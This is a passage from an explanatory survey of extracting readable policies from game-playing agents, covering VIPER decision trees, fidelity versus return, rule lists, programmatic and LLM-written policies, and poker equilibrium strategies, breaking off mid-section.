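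After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps whichever tree scored best in testing. If a teacher has only probabilities for each move, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of the probability in place of the action value Q.

The theory behind VIPER concerns a more general method, Q-DAgger, which uses the same weights. With enough rounds, and with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, at least one of the students satisfies

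teacher's return − student's return ≤ Tε + a roughly constant term

where ε is the lowest average weighted loss that any student of the chosen type could achieve on the collected positions. The corresponding bound for DAgger is uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong move can cost and ε counts unweighted mistakes. In a game where one slip can forfeit everything, u can be as large as T, which brings back the T² of behaviour cloning. Q-DAgger avoids this if the student is accurate in the critical positions. However, the proof requires a convex loss, meaning one with no false minima in which the fitting could get stuck, and decision trees don't have one. VIPER borrows the weights and the loop, but the guarantee doesn't extend to its trees.

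The main test was Atari Pong. The teacher was a network that played from screen images and always got the perfect score of 21. The trees used seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 games each, and Bastani and colleagues compared the smallest trees that reached a given score.

| Pong score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
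| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Both methods can produce a perfect player, but VIPER's tree is about a tenth the size. VIPER became popular, and *MAVIPER* (2022) extended it to games with several learning agents.

The reduction in size may not be general. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison on the original version of Pong and found that trees of the same size played about equally well with or without the weights. They suggest several possible reasons: their teacher may not have had accurate action values, their trees could test more complicated conditions, and they limited the number of leaves instead of the depth. The weights can only help if the teacher's values are good, and the logarithm of a probability is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do.

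### Why fidelity and playing strength differ

Suppose two decision trees each choose a move in the same 100 positions. A wrong move loses 0.01 points in 95 of the positions and 1 point in the other 5. A tree that is right only in the 95 loses 5 points in total, while a tree that is right only in the 5 loses 0.95.

| | Fidelity | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tree right in the 95 minor positions | 95% | 5 × 1 = 5 |
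| Tree right in the 5 critical positions | 5% | 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 |

The tree that nearly always disagrees with the teacher loses less than a fifth as much. VIPER's weights would strongly favour it. The 5 critical positions have a total weight of 5 and the other 95 a total of 0.95, so about 84% of the training examples would come from the critical positions. Neither high fidelity nor strong play implies the other.

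Bastani and colleagues give an extreme example of this, set in a corridor. The teacher starts in the middle, walks left, and turns just before the end into a side passage that holds a prize. A very slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher everywhere except at the turn but earns nothing, while one that always goes right earns nearly as much as the teacher despite disagreeing with it almost everywhere.

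The same thing happens with real students. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods like VIPER sacrifice fidelity, which an explanation needs, to increase return. Their method subtracts a penalty from the student's score for every difference from the teacher's probabilities, and keeps a new student only if this combined score improves. They tested it on small StarCraft II battles, training each kind of student ten times. The results below are for a battle with eight marines on each side.

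| Student | Agrees with teacher | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, with fidelity penalty | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest-neighbour model, with fidelity penalty | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, with fidelity penalty | 76.9% | 78.8% |

All five students agree with the teacher about equally often, but one wins almost no battles and another wins nearly four in five. The two most successful students are a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the moves from the most similar recorded positions, and a support vector machine, which separates the moves with boundaries computed from many features at once. Neither can be read as a short list of questions, as a tree can. In a smaller battle with three marines on each side, the tree trained with the fidelity penalty agreed with the teacher 89.3% of the time and won 87.7% of battles,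 compared with 66.0% and 77.8% for VIPER.

A student can also outscore its teacher. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled a decision tree from a network that lands a simulated spacecraft. The network averaged 149 points and the tree 233. They suggest that the network had overfitted to some quirks of its training and that the simpler tree left them out. Because the tree scores higher, it must be making different moves, so anyone who studied it to find out why the network lands badly could miss the cause.

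Even equal scores don't show that two players would make the same moves. In a simplified version of Pong with one paddle, Bastani and colleagues distilled a perfect network into a 31-node tree that was also perfect in 50 test games. Because a tree is only a set of comparisons, they could use an automatic solver to check every possible starting position. The solver found one, with the ball near the edge of the screen, from which the paddle wavers and may miss. The network did not have this fault. They added one comparison at the top of the tree, and the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. That proof applies only to the tree, and the network may have other, undiscovered faults.

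Someone who wants playing instructions should therefore look at a tree's return, while someone who wants to know what the network does should look at its fidelity. Preferably, fidelity should also be reported separately for positions where a mistake greatly lowers the return, because a single average would not show the failure of the 95% tree in the worked example.

### Treating some mistakes as smaller than others

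VIPER's weights depend on the worst move in a position, even if the student would choose a different one. Suppose the teacher's best move is worth 1.00, the second best 0.98 and the third 0. VIPER gives this position a weight of 1 and penalizes both alternatives equally. Li and colleagues instead penalize each move by the value it loses, which is 0.02 for the second move and 1 for the third. A small tree that can't match the teacher everywhere can then choose the second-best move with little penalty. They call this the policy improvement criterion, and one version adds a fixed penalty for any disagreement with the teacher. They train their trees only on the teacher's games.

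They tested the method on a commercial fighting game with about 200 features.

| Player | Average return |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 44.3 ± 19.9 |
| Tree, behaviour cloning | 187.7 ± 18.8 |
| Tree, VIPER weights without new games | 189.3 ± 19.1 |
| Tree, policy improvement criterion | 190.8 ± 17.5 |
| Tree, same with disagreement penalty | 195.2 ± 12.4 |
| Teacher network | 194.2 ± 17.8 |

The four trees' spreads overlap with each other and with the network's, so their order is weak evidence that one method is better. Plain imitation already comes close to the network here. The methods differed much more clearly in Pong, where a tree with VIPER's weights but no new games was about as faithful to the teacher as a tree made with the new criterion, but averaged −7.6 points, compared with 21.0 for the new-criterion tree.

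Li and colleagues also compared which features the trees relied on when attacking. The tree fitted with the new criterion mainly used the stage that a combination of blows had reached, while the behaviour-cloning tree mainly used the distance to the opponent and the energy available. They prefer the first account because chaining blows is the best strategy in this game. But both trees imitate the same network and earn similar returns, so the explanation a reader gets depends on the fitting method. The first account is probably better advice for playing the game, but that doesn't make it a more accurate description of the network.

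A *rule list* is an alternative to a tree: a series of if-then rules that the reader tries in order, using the first one that applies. *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) shortens such lists by letting the student choose freely among moves that the teacher rates about equally good. A move qualifies if the teacher gives it at least 90% of the probability it gives its most probable move.

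The first example is a 20-by-20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner. From most squares, going up and going right are equally good. If the training examples record one of these moves at random, the algorithm finds patterns in the randomness and divides the grid into many regions. If they list both moves as acceptable, two rules are enough: go right until the last column, then go up. These rules lead the agent through a patch of mud near the centre, which the teacher avoids. A second stage compares the rules with the teacher during play, collects the positions where they disagree, and splits the rules responsible. For the grid, this produced seven rules that avoid the mud.

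In a Mario game with rewards for red coins, the first stage produced ten rules. One of them is to move right if there is a brick at a certain spot and a red coin directly in front. Seven of the ten make Mario jump, and he can't finish the level by following the list. After the second stage, the rules scored about as well as the teacher over 50 games, but they were harder to read. One of the new rules has seven conditions, including that a particular square contains no red coin, blue coin or impassable border. Coppens and colleagues keep the ten original rules as a readable overview, though these can't finish the level on their own, and show the refinements beneath them.

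Another way to keep rules short is to cover only part of the policy. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025) extract rules only for situations where a Pac-Man agent consistently makes or avoids a particular move. One rule is that the agent goes north if the nearest pellet is to the north, the second ghost is to the west, and no wall blocks either direction. The researchers then use the game's symmetry to derive matching rules for other directions and force the agent to follow them. If its score improves, it had learned the right response in one direction but not in the others. They found policy weaknesses in all eleven test environments, six of which were versions of Pac-Man. The rules are useful for finding such gaps, but they don't describe the rest of the policy.

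### Editing the tree

A person who finds a fault in a tree can correct it directly. Kohler and colleagues (2024) convert their trees into short Python programs made of only if-else statements. The conditions can compare two features, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. An ordinary tree needs a series of separate cutoffs to approximate that comparison. With up to 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the teacher networks on six of eight Atari games.

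In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and is supposed to bring divers to the surface. The agent gets points for destroying enemies but none for rescuing divers, so it mostly ignored the rescues. The researchers added one line at the start of a 32-node program. The line sends the submarine up whenever a diver's recorded horizontal position is above zero. The share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%.

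In Pong, one of the tree's six questions used the height of the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9% correlated, and either works in the normal game. When the researchers replaced the paddle's height with the ball's, the tree played just as well in the normal game and no longer did badly in a version where the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. CART may choose either height because of tiny differences in the examples, so it is hard to tell from the tree alone which one the network uses. But earlier experiments had shown that many trained networks fail when the opponent stands still, which makes it more plausible that the tree copied its reliance on the paddle from the network.

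The same study includes a case where the teacher's rule is known. A human expert's plan for fertilizing a simulated field applies set amounts at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The distilled program chose exactly the same amounts (100% fidelity), but it tests differences such as nitrogen minus days since planting, or nitrogen minus plant mass. The researchers note that these features make agronomic sense, and an expert confirmed this. But the expert's plan depends only on the date, so a tree can match every recorded choice without using the teacher's rule.

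### How large can a readable tree be?

The 769-node Pong tree has 384 questions. A reader can find one move by following a single route, which would take about nine questions if the tree were evenly balanced, but has to go through all 384 to check what the tree does in general. Kohler and colleagues (2025) estimate these two kinds of effort separately, using the time a computer takes to choose one move for the first and the size of the program in bytes for the second. To make the comparison fair, they first write every student as a plain sequence of arithmetic and if-statements.

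Trees are easier than small neural networks by the first measure, but a compact network can be easier than a tree by the second. The type of student that best balanced simplicity and score varied by game, with a tree doing best in Pong and a small network in a spacecraft-landing task. The number of features had by far the largest effect on how quickly a good student could choose its move. Some fairly simple students solved Pong, which has 20 features in this version, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180.

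These measures agree with earlier studies of human readers in some respects, for instance that people find large trees harder than small ones. But the 2025 study had no human readers, and neither measure accounts for what the features mean. The program printed in the paper calls its inputs s[0] and s[1]. Renaming them "position" and "speed" would make the program much easier for a person to understand, but it would score as less readable because it would take up more bytes. In their 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to rate Pong policies from four methods, and the tree programs got the highest ratings for clarity and trust. These ratings don't show whether the practitioners could predict the agent's next move.

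Ringer and Tokic start from large trees, with up to 1,024 leaves, and prune them. Their method runs the tree, counts how often play passes through each node, and removes the least-used nodes in batches. After each cut, it runs the tree again to check that the return hasn't fallen too far. They call this a non-inferiority test, a term from medical trials for a check that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. If a batch fails, the method halves it and tries again, so that it can keep rarely used nodes that are sometimes crucial, as with the 5 critical positions in the worked example.

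The user sets the margins. Suppose the original tree scores 200, a single cut may lower the score by up to 10 points, and the score may never fall below 160. If the current tree scores 185, the next one must score at least 175. If the current tree scores 230, the next needs only 190, because the required score is never higher than the original score minus the single-cut margin. Successive cuts can therefore lower the original score by up to 40 points in total. The check compares the measured averages directly, without the confidence interval used in a medical trial, so chance can decide whether a cut passes.

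Chance is a serious concern in their results for a version of the landing task.

| Leaves | Average return | Share of the network's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 90% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves keeps 87% of the original tree's return with about 3% of its leaves. It also scores much better than the earlier trees with 116 and 126 leaves. Some of the branches removed in between may have been harmful, but the scores vary so widely that some of the recovery could be luck. The tests covered control problems and simulated robots, so it is unclear how far trees for games like Pong or Mario would shrink. The method checks only the return and never compares the pruned tree with the network again, so each cut can make the tree a less accurate account of the network while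 its score stays within the margin.

Ringer and Tokic measure readability only by the number of leaves, though they acknowledge that a larger tree with clear features may be easier to understand than a smaller one. Michie's chess tree "for Martians" supports this. It had only about a ninth as many nodes as VIPER's perfect Pong player, but it lacked the named concepts that made Shapiro's version understandable.

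## Can the policy be written as a program or as named tactics?

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can need many branches to express a simple idea. For example, to follow the rule "complete a line if you can" in noughts and crosses, a tree that asks about single squares has to distinguish 24 cases, because there are eight lines and the gap can be in any of three places on each. A program needs only a loop that checks each line for one of the player's "pairs", the pattern that MIPlain's rules use, and fills the empty square. It can reuse that named pattern to spot the opponent's threats.

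Programs can also use earlier observations and call ready-made routines. The code policies in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a study of games with several agents, can call a path-finding routine, so one line of code replaces a long list of questions about walls and corridors. The steps are still there inside the routine, but a reader who knows what a shortest path is doesn't need to look at them.

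However, good programs are hard to find. CART can build a tree by adding one question after another, but changing a single symbol in a program can ruin its play. Researchers therefore need a way to narrow the search.

### A search guided by a network

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) used a restricted language and a trained network to narrow the search for a program. They tested the method mainly on TORCS, a car-racing simulator in which the agent reads 29 sensors and sets the steering and acceleration.

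Every candidate program had to fit a template, which they call a sketch. The racing sketch allows if-then-else conditions on the sensors, and each branch is a PID controller, a standard engineering device for holding a reading at a target. The controller computes

action = c₁ × (target − reading) + c₂ × (sum of recent differences from the target) + c₃ × (previous reading − current reading)

and the search fills in the conditions and the numbers. One acceleration program it found aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track and 0.40 otherwise. The constants are 3.97, 0.01 and 48.79 in both cases. If the engine speed is steady at 0.42, the output is about +0.08 in the middle of the track and −0.08 elsewhere. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

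To find such a program, the method first trains a neural network to drive and records its actions during a lap. It then tries programs similar in structure to the current one, preferring short ones, and adjusts their numbers to match the network's outputs as closely as possible. The best program then drives a lap, and the network supplies new examples from that lap, as in DAgger. The search stops when the return no longer improves. Imitating the network is easier than optimizing the return directly, because the return can jump erratically after a small change to a program.

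| Driver | Lap time, easier track | Lap time, harder track |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0:54.27 | 1:49.66 |
| Program, guided by the network | 1:01.56 | 2:38.87 |
| Same, without if-statements | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| Program, found without the network | 2:07.09 | none in 12 hours |

The guided program is 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one. Without the sketch, the search found no program in 12 hours that could finish either race. The if-statements saved only 0.04 seconds a lap on the easier track, so a condition that looks like a driving tactic may have little effect on lap time.

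On four tracks that neither had trained on, the program finished every race and the network crashed in every one. The program also steered more smoothly. These differences are good reasons to use the program, but they also show that it is not a readable version of the network's policy, so it can't explain why the network crashes. Verma and colleagues consider interpretability hard to demonstrate by experiment and did not test whether people could understand the programs.

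### Spatial features in board games

A tree for Pong chooses among only a few moves, but one for a board game such as chess would have to choose among thousands. Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, avoid this by using features that describe a candidate move instead of the whole position. A typical feature is "this move places a stone between two white stones". Its value is 1 if the pattern around the move matches and 0 otherwise, and it applies anywhere on the board, including when rotated or mirrored.

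The original policy is linear. Each feature has a weight, and the score of move a in position s is the sum of the weights of the features that match:

z(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + θ₂φ₂(s, a) + …

where φ is a feature's value and θ its weight. The probability of a move is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. If one move matches features with weights 1.5 and 0.5 and another matches none, their scores are 2 and 0, and the policy plays the first about 7.4 times as often. Training starts with between 72 and 452 simple features, depending on the game, and combines them into up to 400 more complicated ones. The policy learns to imitate a search program that plays against itself, and a few hundred games can be enough.

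Each feature is easy to draw, but hundreds of weights are hard to interpret because many features overlap. In chess, a pawn can move diagonally only to capture, so the features "pawn moves diagonally" and "pawn moves diagonally onto an enemy piece" always match the same moves. Training could give the weight to either feature or split it between them, so a small weight doesn't mean that a pattern is unimportant.

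Soemers and colleagues fit small trees to the policy to reduce the number of features. A tree with at most five questions about each move contains at most 31 different features. In some trees, each leaf gives the move's score, which means little until a reader compares it with the scores of other moves. In others, each leaf gives the chances that the move is in the best quarter, the middle half or the worst quarter of the legal moves, or estimates how close the move comes to being the best one. They also tried trees that form a single chain of if-then rules.

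They tested these players in 43 games, from noughts and crosses to chess and Go. Playing strength tended to fall as the answers became simpler, and the chains of rules were the weakest. Trees that gave scores played nearly as well as the full policy. In the 30 larger games, the researchers also used the policies to guide a search program with one second per move, and played it against the same search without guidance.

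| Policy guiding the search | Mean win rate | Median win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, 1 question | 64% | 61% |
| Tree, up to 3 questions | 70% | 69% |
| Tree, up to 5 questions | 66% | 63% |
| Tree, up to 10 questions | 59% | 67% |
| Full policy | 58% | 69% |

Here the smaller trees perform no worse on average than the full policy. Evaluating hundreds of features takes time that the program could spend searching, which probably explains why the full policy does very badly in some games and so has a poor mean despite a good median.

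For noughts and crosses, one single-question tree recommends blocking two adjacent enemy marks in a row or column by playing at the end of the line. Another, with a different kind of answer at its leaves, in effect recommends playing in the centre. Both tactics are sensible, but a beginner would get a different "most important tactic" depending on the type of tree.

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. The first test in one tree identifies moves that cut between two enemy stones that could otherwise link up. The tree gives such moves a 22% chance of being the best, compared with 1% for others, and Hex players would recognise the idea. Another tree begins by strongly discouraging every move in the second ring of cells from the edge. Soemers and colleagues know of no strategic reason for this and suspect that it comes from the weakness of the search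 players used in training. A third tree slightly discourages moves along the opponent's edges, but it rates nearly all moves as average, so it is of little use to a person.

### Evolving the features

*Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming* (Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues, 2025) uses genetic programming to write the features as small programs. Each program checks what is on one or more squares. Genetic programming starts with random programs, then changes or recombines the best ones over many generations. A program's score is the share of recorded positions in which its check is true. The method saves the best program every 50 generations, then fits a decision tree that uses the saved programs to predict the agent's moves.

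The agent being explained was a minimax player, which chooses moves by looking ahead through the possible replies, so its policy was not learned. It played 100 games of noughts and crosses against a random opponent, giving 319 positions. Evolution produced 1,000 feature programs, of which the tree used only 21. In one position, the tree checks that the player has the first two squares of a column and that the third is empty, then completes the column. A person can follow this easily, but it is a reconstruction, since the minimax player found the move by searching and had no rule about columns.

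The same method failed in Connect 4, where players drop pieces into a grid and try to get four in a row. Eberhardinger and colleagues recorded 439 positions and evolved 2,000 programs, and the tree used 379 of them as features. With almost one feature for every position, the tree was close to a list of individual cases, and the researchers found it incomprehensible. Many of the features checked only one or two squares, which is too few to describe a threat of four in a row. The scoring rule is partly responsible because it rewards checks that are often true, whether or not they help predict a move. For example, a program that compares a square with itself gets the highest possible score. The researchers suggest rewarding programs that examine more squares, and adding the rules of the game and operations such as counting pieces.

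### Chess tactics as logical rules

Chess players already have names for many useful patterns. Krishnan and Martens (2022), in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, represent such patterns as logical rules, each of which suggests a move when its pattern occurs. The fork rule, for instance, matches if a piece can move to a square where it attacks both the enemy king and another piece. A set of such rules is not a complete policy, because in some positions no rule applies and in others several rules suggest different moves.

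The rules come from inductive logic programming, which learns from examples and background definitions. Suppose the examples show that a knight on d4 can move to c6 and e6 but not to b6, and the definitions include which squares are an L-shape apart. The program can then work out that a knight moves in an L. Krishnan and Martens adapted seven existing patterns to suggest moves. An older system, PAL, had learned these patterns in 1992 from examples labelled by a person, not from a strong chess program.

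They measured each tactic's coverage, the share of positions in which it applies, and its divergence, which compares its suggestions with a chess engine's best move. For up to three suggestions in order, the divergence in one position is

E₁/log₂2 + E₂/log₂3 + E₃/log₂4

where E is the difference between the engine's evaluations of its own best move and the suggested move. The final figure is an average over the positions where the tactic applies. The test used 325,830 positions from online games and two engines: Stockfish 14, one of the strongest, and Maia, trained to play like a human beginner. Both looked only one move ahead.

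| Tactic | Coverage | Divergence from Stockfish | Divergence from Maia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 96% | 379 | 9.2 |
| Discovered threat | 96% | 376 | 1.2 |
| Pin | 79% | 526 | 4.9 |
| Check | 45% | 549 | 4.0 |
| Fork | 32% | 676 | 4.7 |
| Skewer | 22% | 748 | 5.4 |
| Discovered check | about 0% | 339 | 18.6 |
| Random legal move | 100% | 328 | 8.3 |

Five of the seven tactics are closer to Maia's evaluations than a random move is, and Krishnan and Martens conclude that the tactics resemble a beginner's play. But all seven are worse than random by Stockfish's evaluations. A check or a fork can lose a piece, so advice to play one whenever possible could well be bad.

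The comparison with random moves is also somewhat unfair, because the formula adds up the errors without dividing by the number of suggestions. Three suggestions that lose 50, 100 and 300 hundredths of a pawn score 263, while a single random move that loses 150, their average, scores 150. The tactics and the random moves are also judged on different positions. A fork is possible mainly when pieces are exposed, and in those positions any careless move is likely to be a serious mistake. A fairer baseline would use only positions where the tactic applies and choose as many random moves as the tactic suggests.

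*Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, a follow-up by Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), used a program called Popper to learn rules from 1,297 moves played by beginners. The paper seems to be older than its date, since the most recent work it cites is from 2023. On 100 further positions, the rules' suggestions were closer to the beginners' moves than random moves were, as measured by Stockfish. This shows that the rules can imitate beginners, which was the aim, but not that they would improve anyone's chess. Neither this paper nor the earlier one tested the rules on people.

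### Programs written by language models

Language models can write a strategy directly, using what they already know about code and games. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) uses one to write and revise Python programs that play Atari games, and reports competitive scores. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to games in which the best strategy depends on the opponent. The method keeps a collection of programs and computes a mixture of them that no program in the collection can beat on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the rules and either a description or the code of the programs in this mixture, then writes a new program to beat it. In some versions, the model revises the program after seeing its results. The new program joins the collection, and the process repeats for 20 rounds.

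One test was rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws against 43 programs, mostly from old competitions. A mixture of the written programs won about 160 more throws than it lost on average, and its worst result was a net loss of 38. A neural network trained in the same kind of loop averaged a net loss of 109, but it is a weak baseline because random throws would average about zero. ContRM, an earlier agent trained by self-play, did slightly better than the written programs, with an average net win of 165 and a worst result of a net loss of 16.

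The strongest single program would have finished between second and third in the original competition. It contains 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw and weights each method's vote by the fifth power of its recent score, so a method with twice the score counts 32 times as much. A Python programmer can read each part, but nobody could work out the next throw in their head.

The best program for a small poker game is easier to learn from. It estimates how often the opponent folds and uses this to value a raise:

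value of raising = f × pot + (1 − f) × average result if called

where f is the estimated chance of a fold. Suppose the pot is 10, and a raise with a weak hand would lose 2 on average if the opponent called. Against someone who never folds, raising is worth −2, so the program should not bluff. Against someone who always folds, it is worth 10 whatever the cards. Hennes and colleagues tested the method against a computed equilibrium strategy and two crude players, one that always calls and one that folds whenever possible. Its strongest version lost only about 4 chips per 100-hand match to the equilibrium strategy and won more from the three opponents on average than that strategy did (49 against 40). The advantage came from exploiting the player that always calls.

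*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much harder test. It used 12 games from a programming competition at Tsinghua University and 1,920 programs that people had entered. An AI agent read the rules, wrote a program, studied replays of its matches, and revised the code. It could test against 128 chosen opponents and request 16 evaluations against the whole field. The strongest agent, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, reached first place in six of the 12 games. No agent came first in the other six, which mostly have longer rules. A first-place program had a higher rating than every human program, but might still lose to the best of them. The agents also got feedback from the same opponents that determined their rank, so these results don't show how they would do against new ones.

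The history of revisions can be as informative as the finished code. In *Dorado*, players recruit heroes, mine gold and attack each other's bases. A mine produces gold only at the rate of its best miner, so sending several heroes to one mine is wasteful. The model GLM-5.3 started at rank 41 and made these changes, among others:

| Change to the program | Rank afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stop counting dead heroes as miners; spread the others out | 29 |
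| Penalise sending two heroes to one mine more heavily | 18 |
| Keep track of when each mine is open | 14 |
| Spend upgrades on two main heroes while protecting mining income | 3 |
| Counter-attack with one hero, but only after sustained aggression | 2 |

Each of these would make sense as advice to a human player. The model also tried four heroes, which dropped the program to rank 46, and then went back to its best version. One evaluation per revision can't show exactly how much a particular line contributed, but it is better evidence than the code alone.

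Across the 84 best programs, one per agent for seven agents in each game, hand-written rules and scoring formulas made up an average of 79% of the decision-making code. A program can still be hard to understand as a whole, even though these parts are readable. The *Dorado* program is more than 470 lines long, and any line may interact with others.

All of this code is itself the policy, so there is no separate network that it might misrepresent. But the comments that a language model adds to explain the code have no effect on play, so they can be wrong even when the program works perfectly.

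### A playbook that the agent reads

A strategy can also be ordinary text that a language model consults while it plays. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent that starts with a list of possible actions but not the game's rules. As the agent gains experience, a language model updates a rulebook of how the game works and a playbook of advice. During later games, the same model reads both, predicts the result of each available action, and chooses which action to take.

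The games were small. The agent won 54% of Minesweeper games on a 5-by-5 grid with three mines, solved 84% of Sokoban puzzles with a single box, and crossed a 6-by-6 frozen lake with holes 97% of the time. Before training, the same model won only 26% of Minesweeper games, even with the correct rules. One useful entry in its playbook is that if a revealed number equals the number of hidden cells around it, all of those cells are mines. Another is to avoid opening edge and corner cells early, because they give less information.

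This text is only part of the policy, because training on wins and losses also changed the model's weights. The text does affect play, since an agent without the rulebook hardly improved in Minesweeper. But a model that had trained on the frozen lake won 47% of Minesweeper games with its weights fixed, using a new rulebook and playbook. Some of its advantage over the untrained model's 26% may come from general skill stored in the weights, which a person reading the playbook can't see.

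The model also may not follow the text exactly. The published Minesweeper rulebook includes the false statement that no hidden cells remain after a win, when the mines stay covered. In one example of the agent's reasoning, the model correctly predicts a win with only the mines still hidden. It may have used a different version of the rulebook, or it may have ignored the mistake.

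## What simple rules have been drawn from computed poker strategies?

A poker player can try to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, as the program produced by Hennes and colleagues' method does, or can play an equilibrium strategy, which no opponent gains anything by knowing. In poker, an equilibrium strategy usually mixes actions at random in fixed proportions, and the right proportions depend on which cards each player might hold. It is therefore harder to turn into advice than a policy with one best move in each position.

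### Why a mixed strategy is hard to explain

In *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies*, Ganzfried and Yusuf (2017) study a small poker game. Two players each put 50 cents into the pot and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. Player 1 can check (bet nothing) or bet up to $3, in steps of 10 cents. Player 2 then calls (matches the bet) or folds (gives up the pot). If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

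Suppose player 1 is equally likely to hold a 10 or a 1, and player 2 always holds a 5. Both players know this, but player 2 can't see player 1's card. Player 1 should always bet $3 with the 10. With the 1, player 1 can win only by bluffing, and bluffs 75% of the time in equilibrium. The table gives player 1's average winnings per hand, counting the $1 pot, if player 2 makes the best reply.

| How often player 1 bluffs with a 1 | Player 2's best reply | Player 1's average winnings |
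|---|---|---|
| Never | Always fold | $0.50 |
| 75% of the time | Calling and folding are equally good | $0.875 |
| Always | Always call | $0.50 |

The 75% comes from player 2's choice between calling and folding. With a pot of P and a bet of b, a call wins b + P against a bluff and loses b against a strong hand. Calling therefore breaks even on average when there are b/(b + P) bluffs for every strong bet, which here is 3/4.

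At equilibrium, player 2 calls a quarter of the time. A bluff then loses $3 a quarter of the time and wins $1 otherwise, for an average of zero. Checking with a 1 also wins nothing, so the hand gives no reason to bluff 75% of the time instead of 20%. The reason to choose 75% is how player 2 could respond to a different frequency. Explaining why one move is better than another cannot account for this frequency, because the two moves are equally good.

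The mix also depends on both players' *ranges*, meaning the hands each might hold and how likely each hand is. If every card is equally likely for both players, one equilibrium strategy for player 1 is:

| Card | What player 1 does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Bets $0.10 (9.1%), $0.60 (26.6%) or $1.80 (64.3%) |
| 2 | Checks (66.0%), bets $0.30 (23.1%) or $0.60 (10.9%) |
| 3 to 6 | Checks |
| 7 | Bets $0.10 |
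| 8 | Bets $0.30 |
| 9 | Bets $0.60 |
| 10 | Bets $1.80 |

These percentages all follow from b/(b + P). The $1.80 bluffs match 1.80/2.80, or 64.3%. The $0.60 bluffs with the 1 and the 2 add up to 37.5%, which is 0.60/1.60. Studying the row for card 2 alone would not reveal this pattern, because the frequencies make sense only across the whole range.

No-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. Each player has two private cards and shares up to five public ones. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) points out that a player may bet a weak hand because bets with strong hands need to be mixed with bluffs, but check a better hand because it can often win without a bet.

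Mixing also makes the share of matching moves a poor measure of fidelity, so a comparison has to use the probabilities themselves. Two players who each bluff at random with 75% of their 1s will make the same move with only 62.5% of them, although their policies are identical.

### Computed strategies pose the same problem as learned ones

Ganzfried and Yusuf solved each game by linear programming instead of training an agent by self-play. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best values of many quantities under linear constraints. Here it finds the betting frequencies that win the most against the best possible reply. The result is an equilibrium strategy, up to rounding error, without the accidental habits an agent can pick up in training.

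A computed poker strategy is still a large table of numbers. The computation that solved two-player limit hold'em, a variant with fixed bet sizes, needed 6 terabytes to store the average strategy. Like Thompson's chess endgame table, such a file gives the right action without a reason anyone could remember.

### When to make a very small or very large bet

In real poker, each action changes the ranges by making some hidden hands more likely and others less, so memorizing the solution for one set of ranges isn't enough. Ganzfried and Yusuf therefore looked for rules that work across many ranges. They generated and solved 100,000 versions of the ten-card game, each with random probabilities for the two players' cards.

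In the basic version of the learning problem, the inputs are 20 numbers, ten for player 1 and then ten for player 2, giving the chance that the player holds a 1, a 2 or lower, a 3 or lower and so on. The outputs are 310 probabilities, one for each combination of the 31 bet sizes and ten cards.

To measure error, they used *earth mover's distance*, which is based on how much probability has to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Suppose the solution always bets $0.60 with a certain card. A tree that bets $0.70 is one step away out of a possible 30, an error of 0.03 for that card. If it bets $3 instead, it is 24 steps away, an error of 0.8. A measure that compared each bet size separately would treat both errors as equal.

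One option was to memorize a few solved games and copy whichever was closest to the current one. This gave low errors even with a small part of the data, but a player would have to calculate the distance to each memorized game at the table, and the researchers doubted that this counted as understanding. They instead trained decision trees on 64,000 games and tested them on 16,000 others, trying every depth from 3 to 20 and ten ways of presenting the data. The error fell steadily as the trees got deeper, but the number of nodes grew exponentially. A tree of depth 3 has at most 8 leaves, while one of depth 20 can have more than a million.

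They took two rules from a tree of depth 4:

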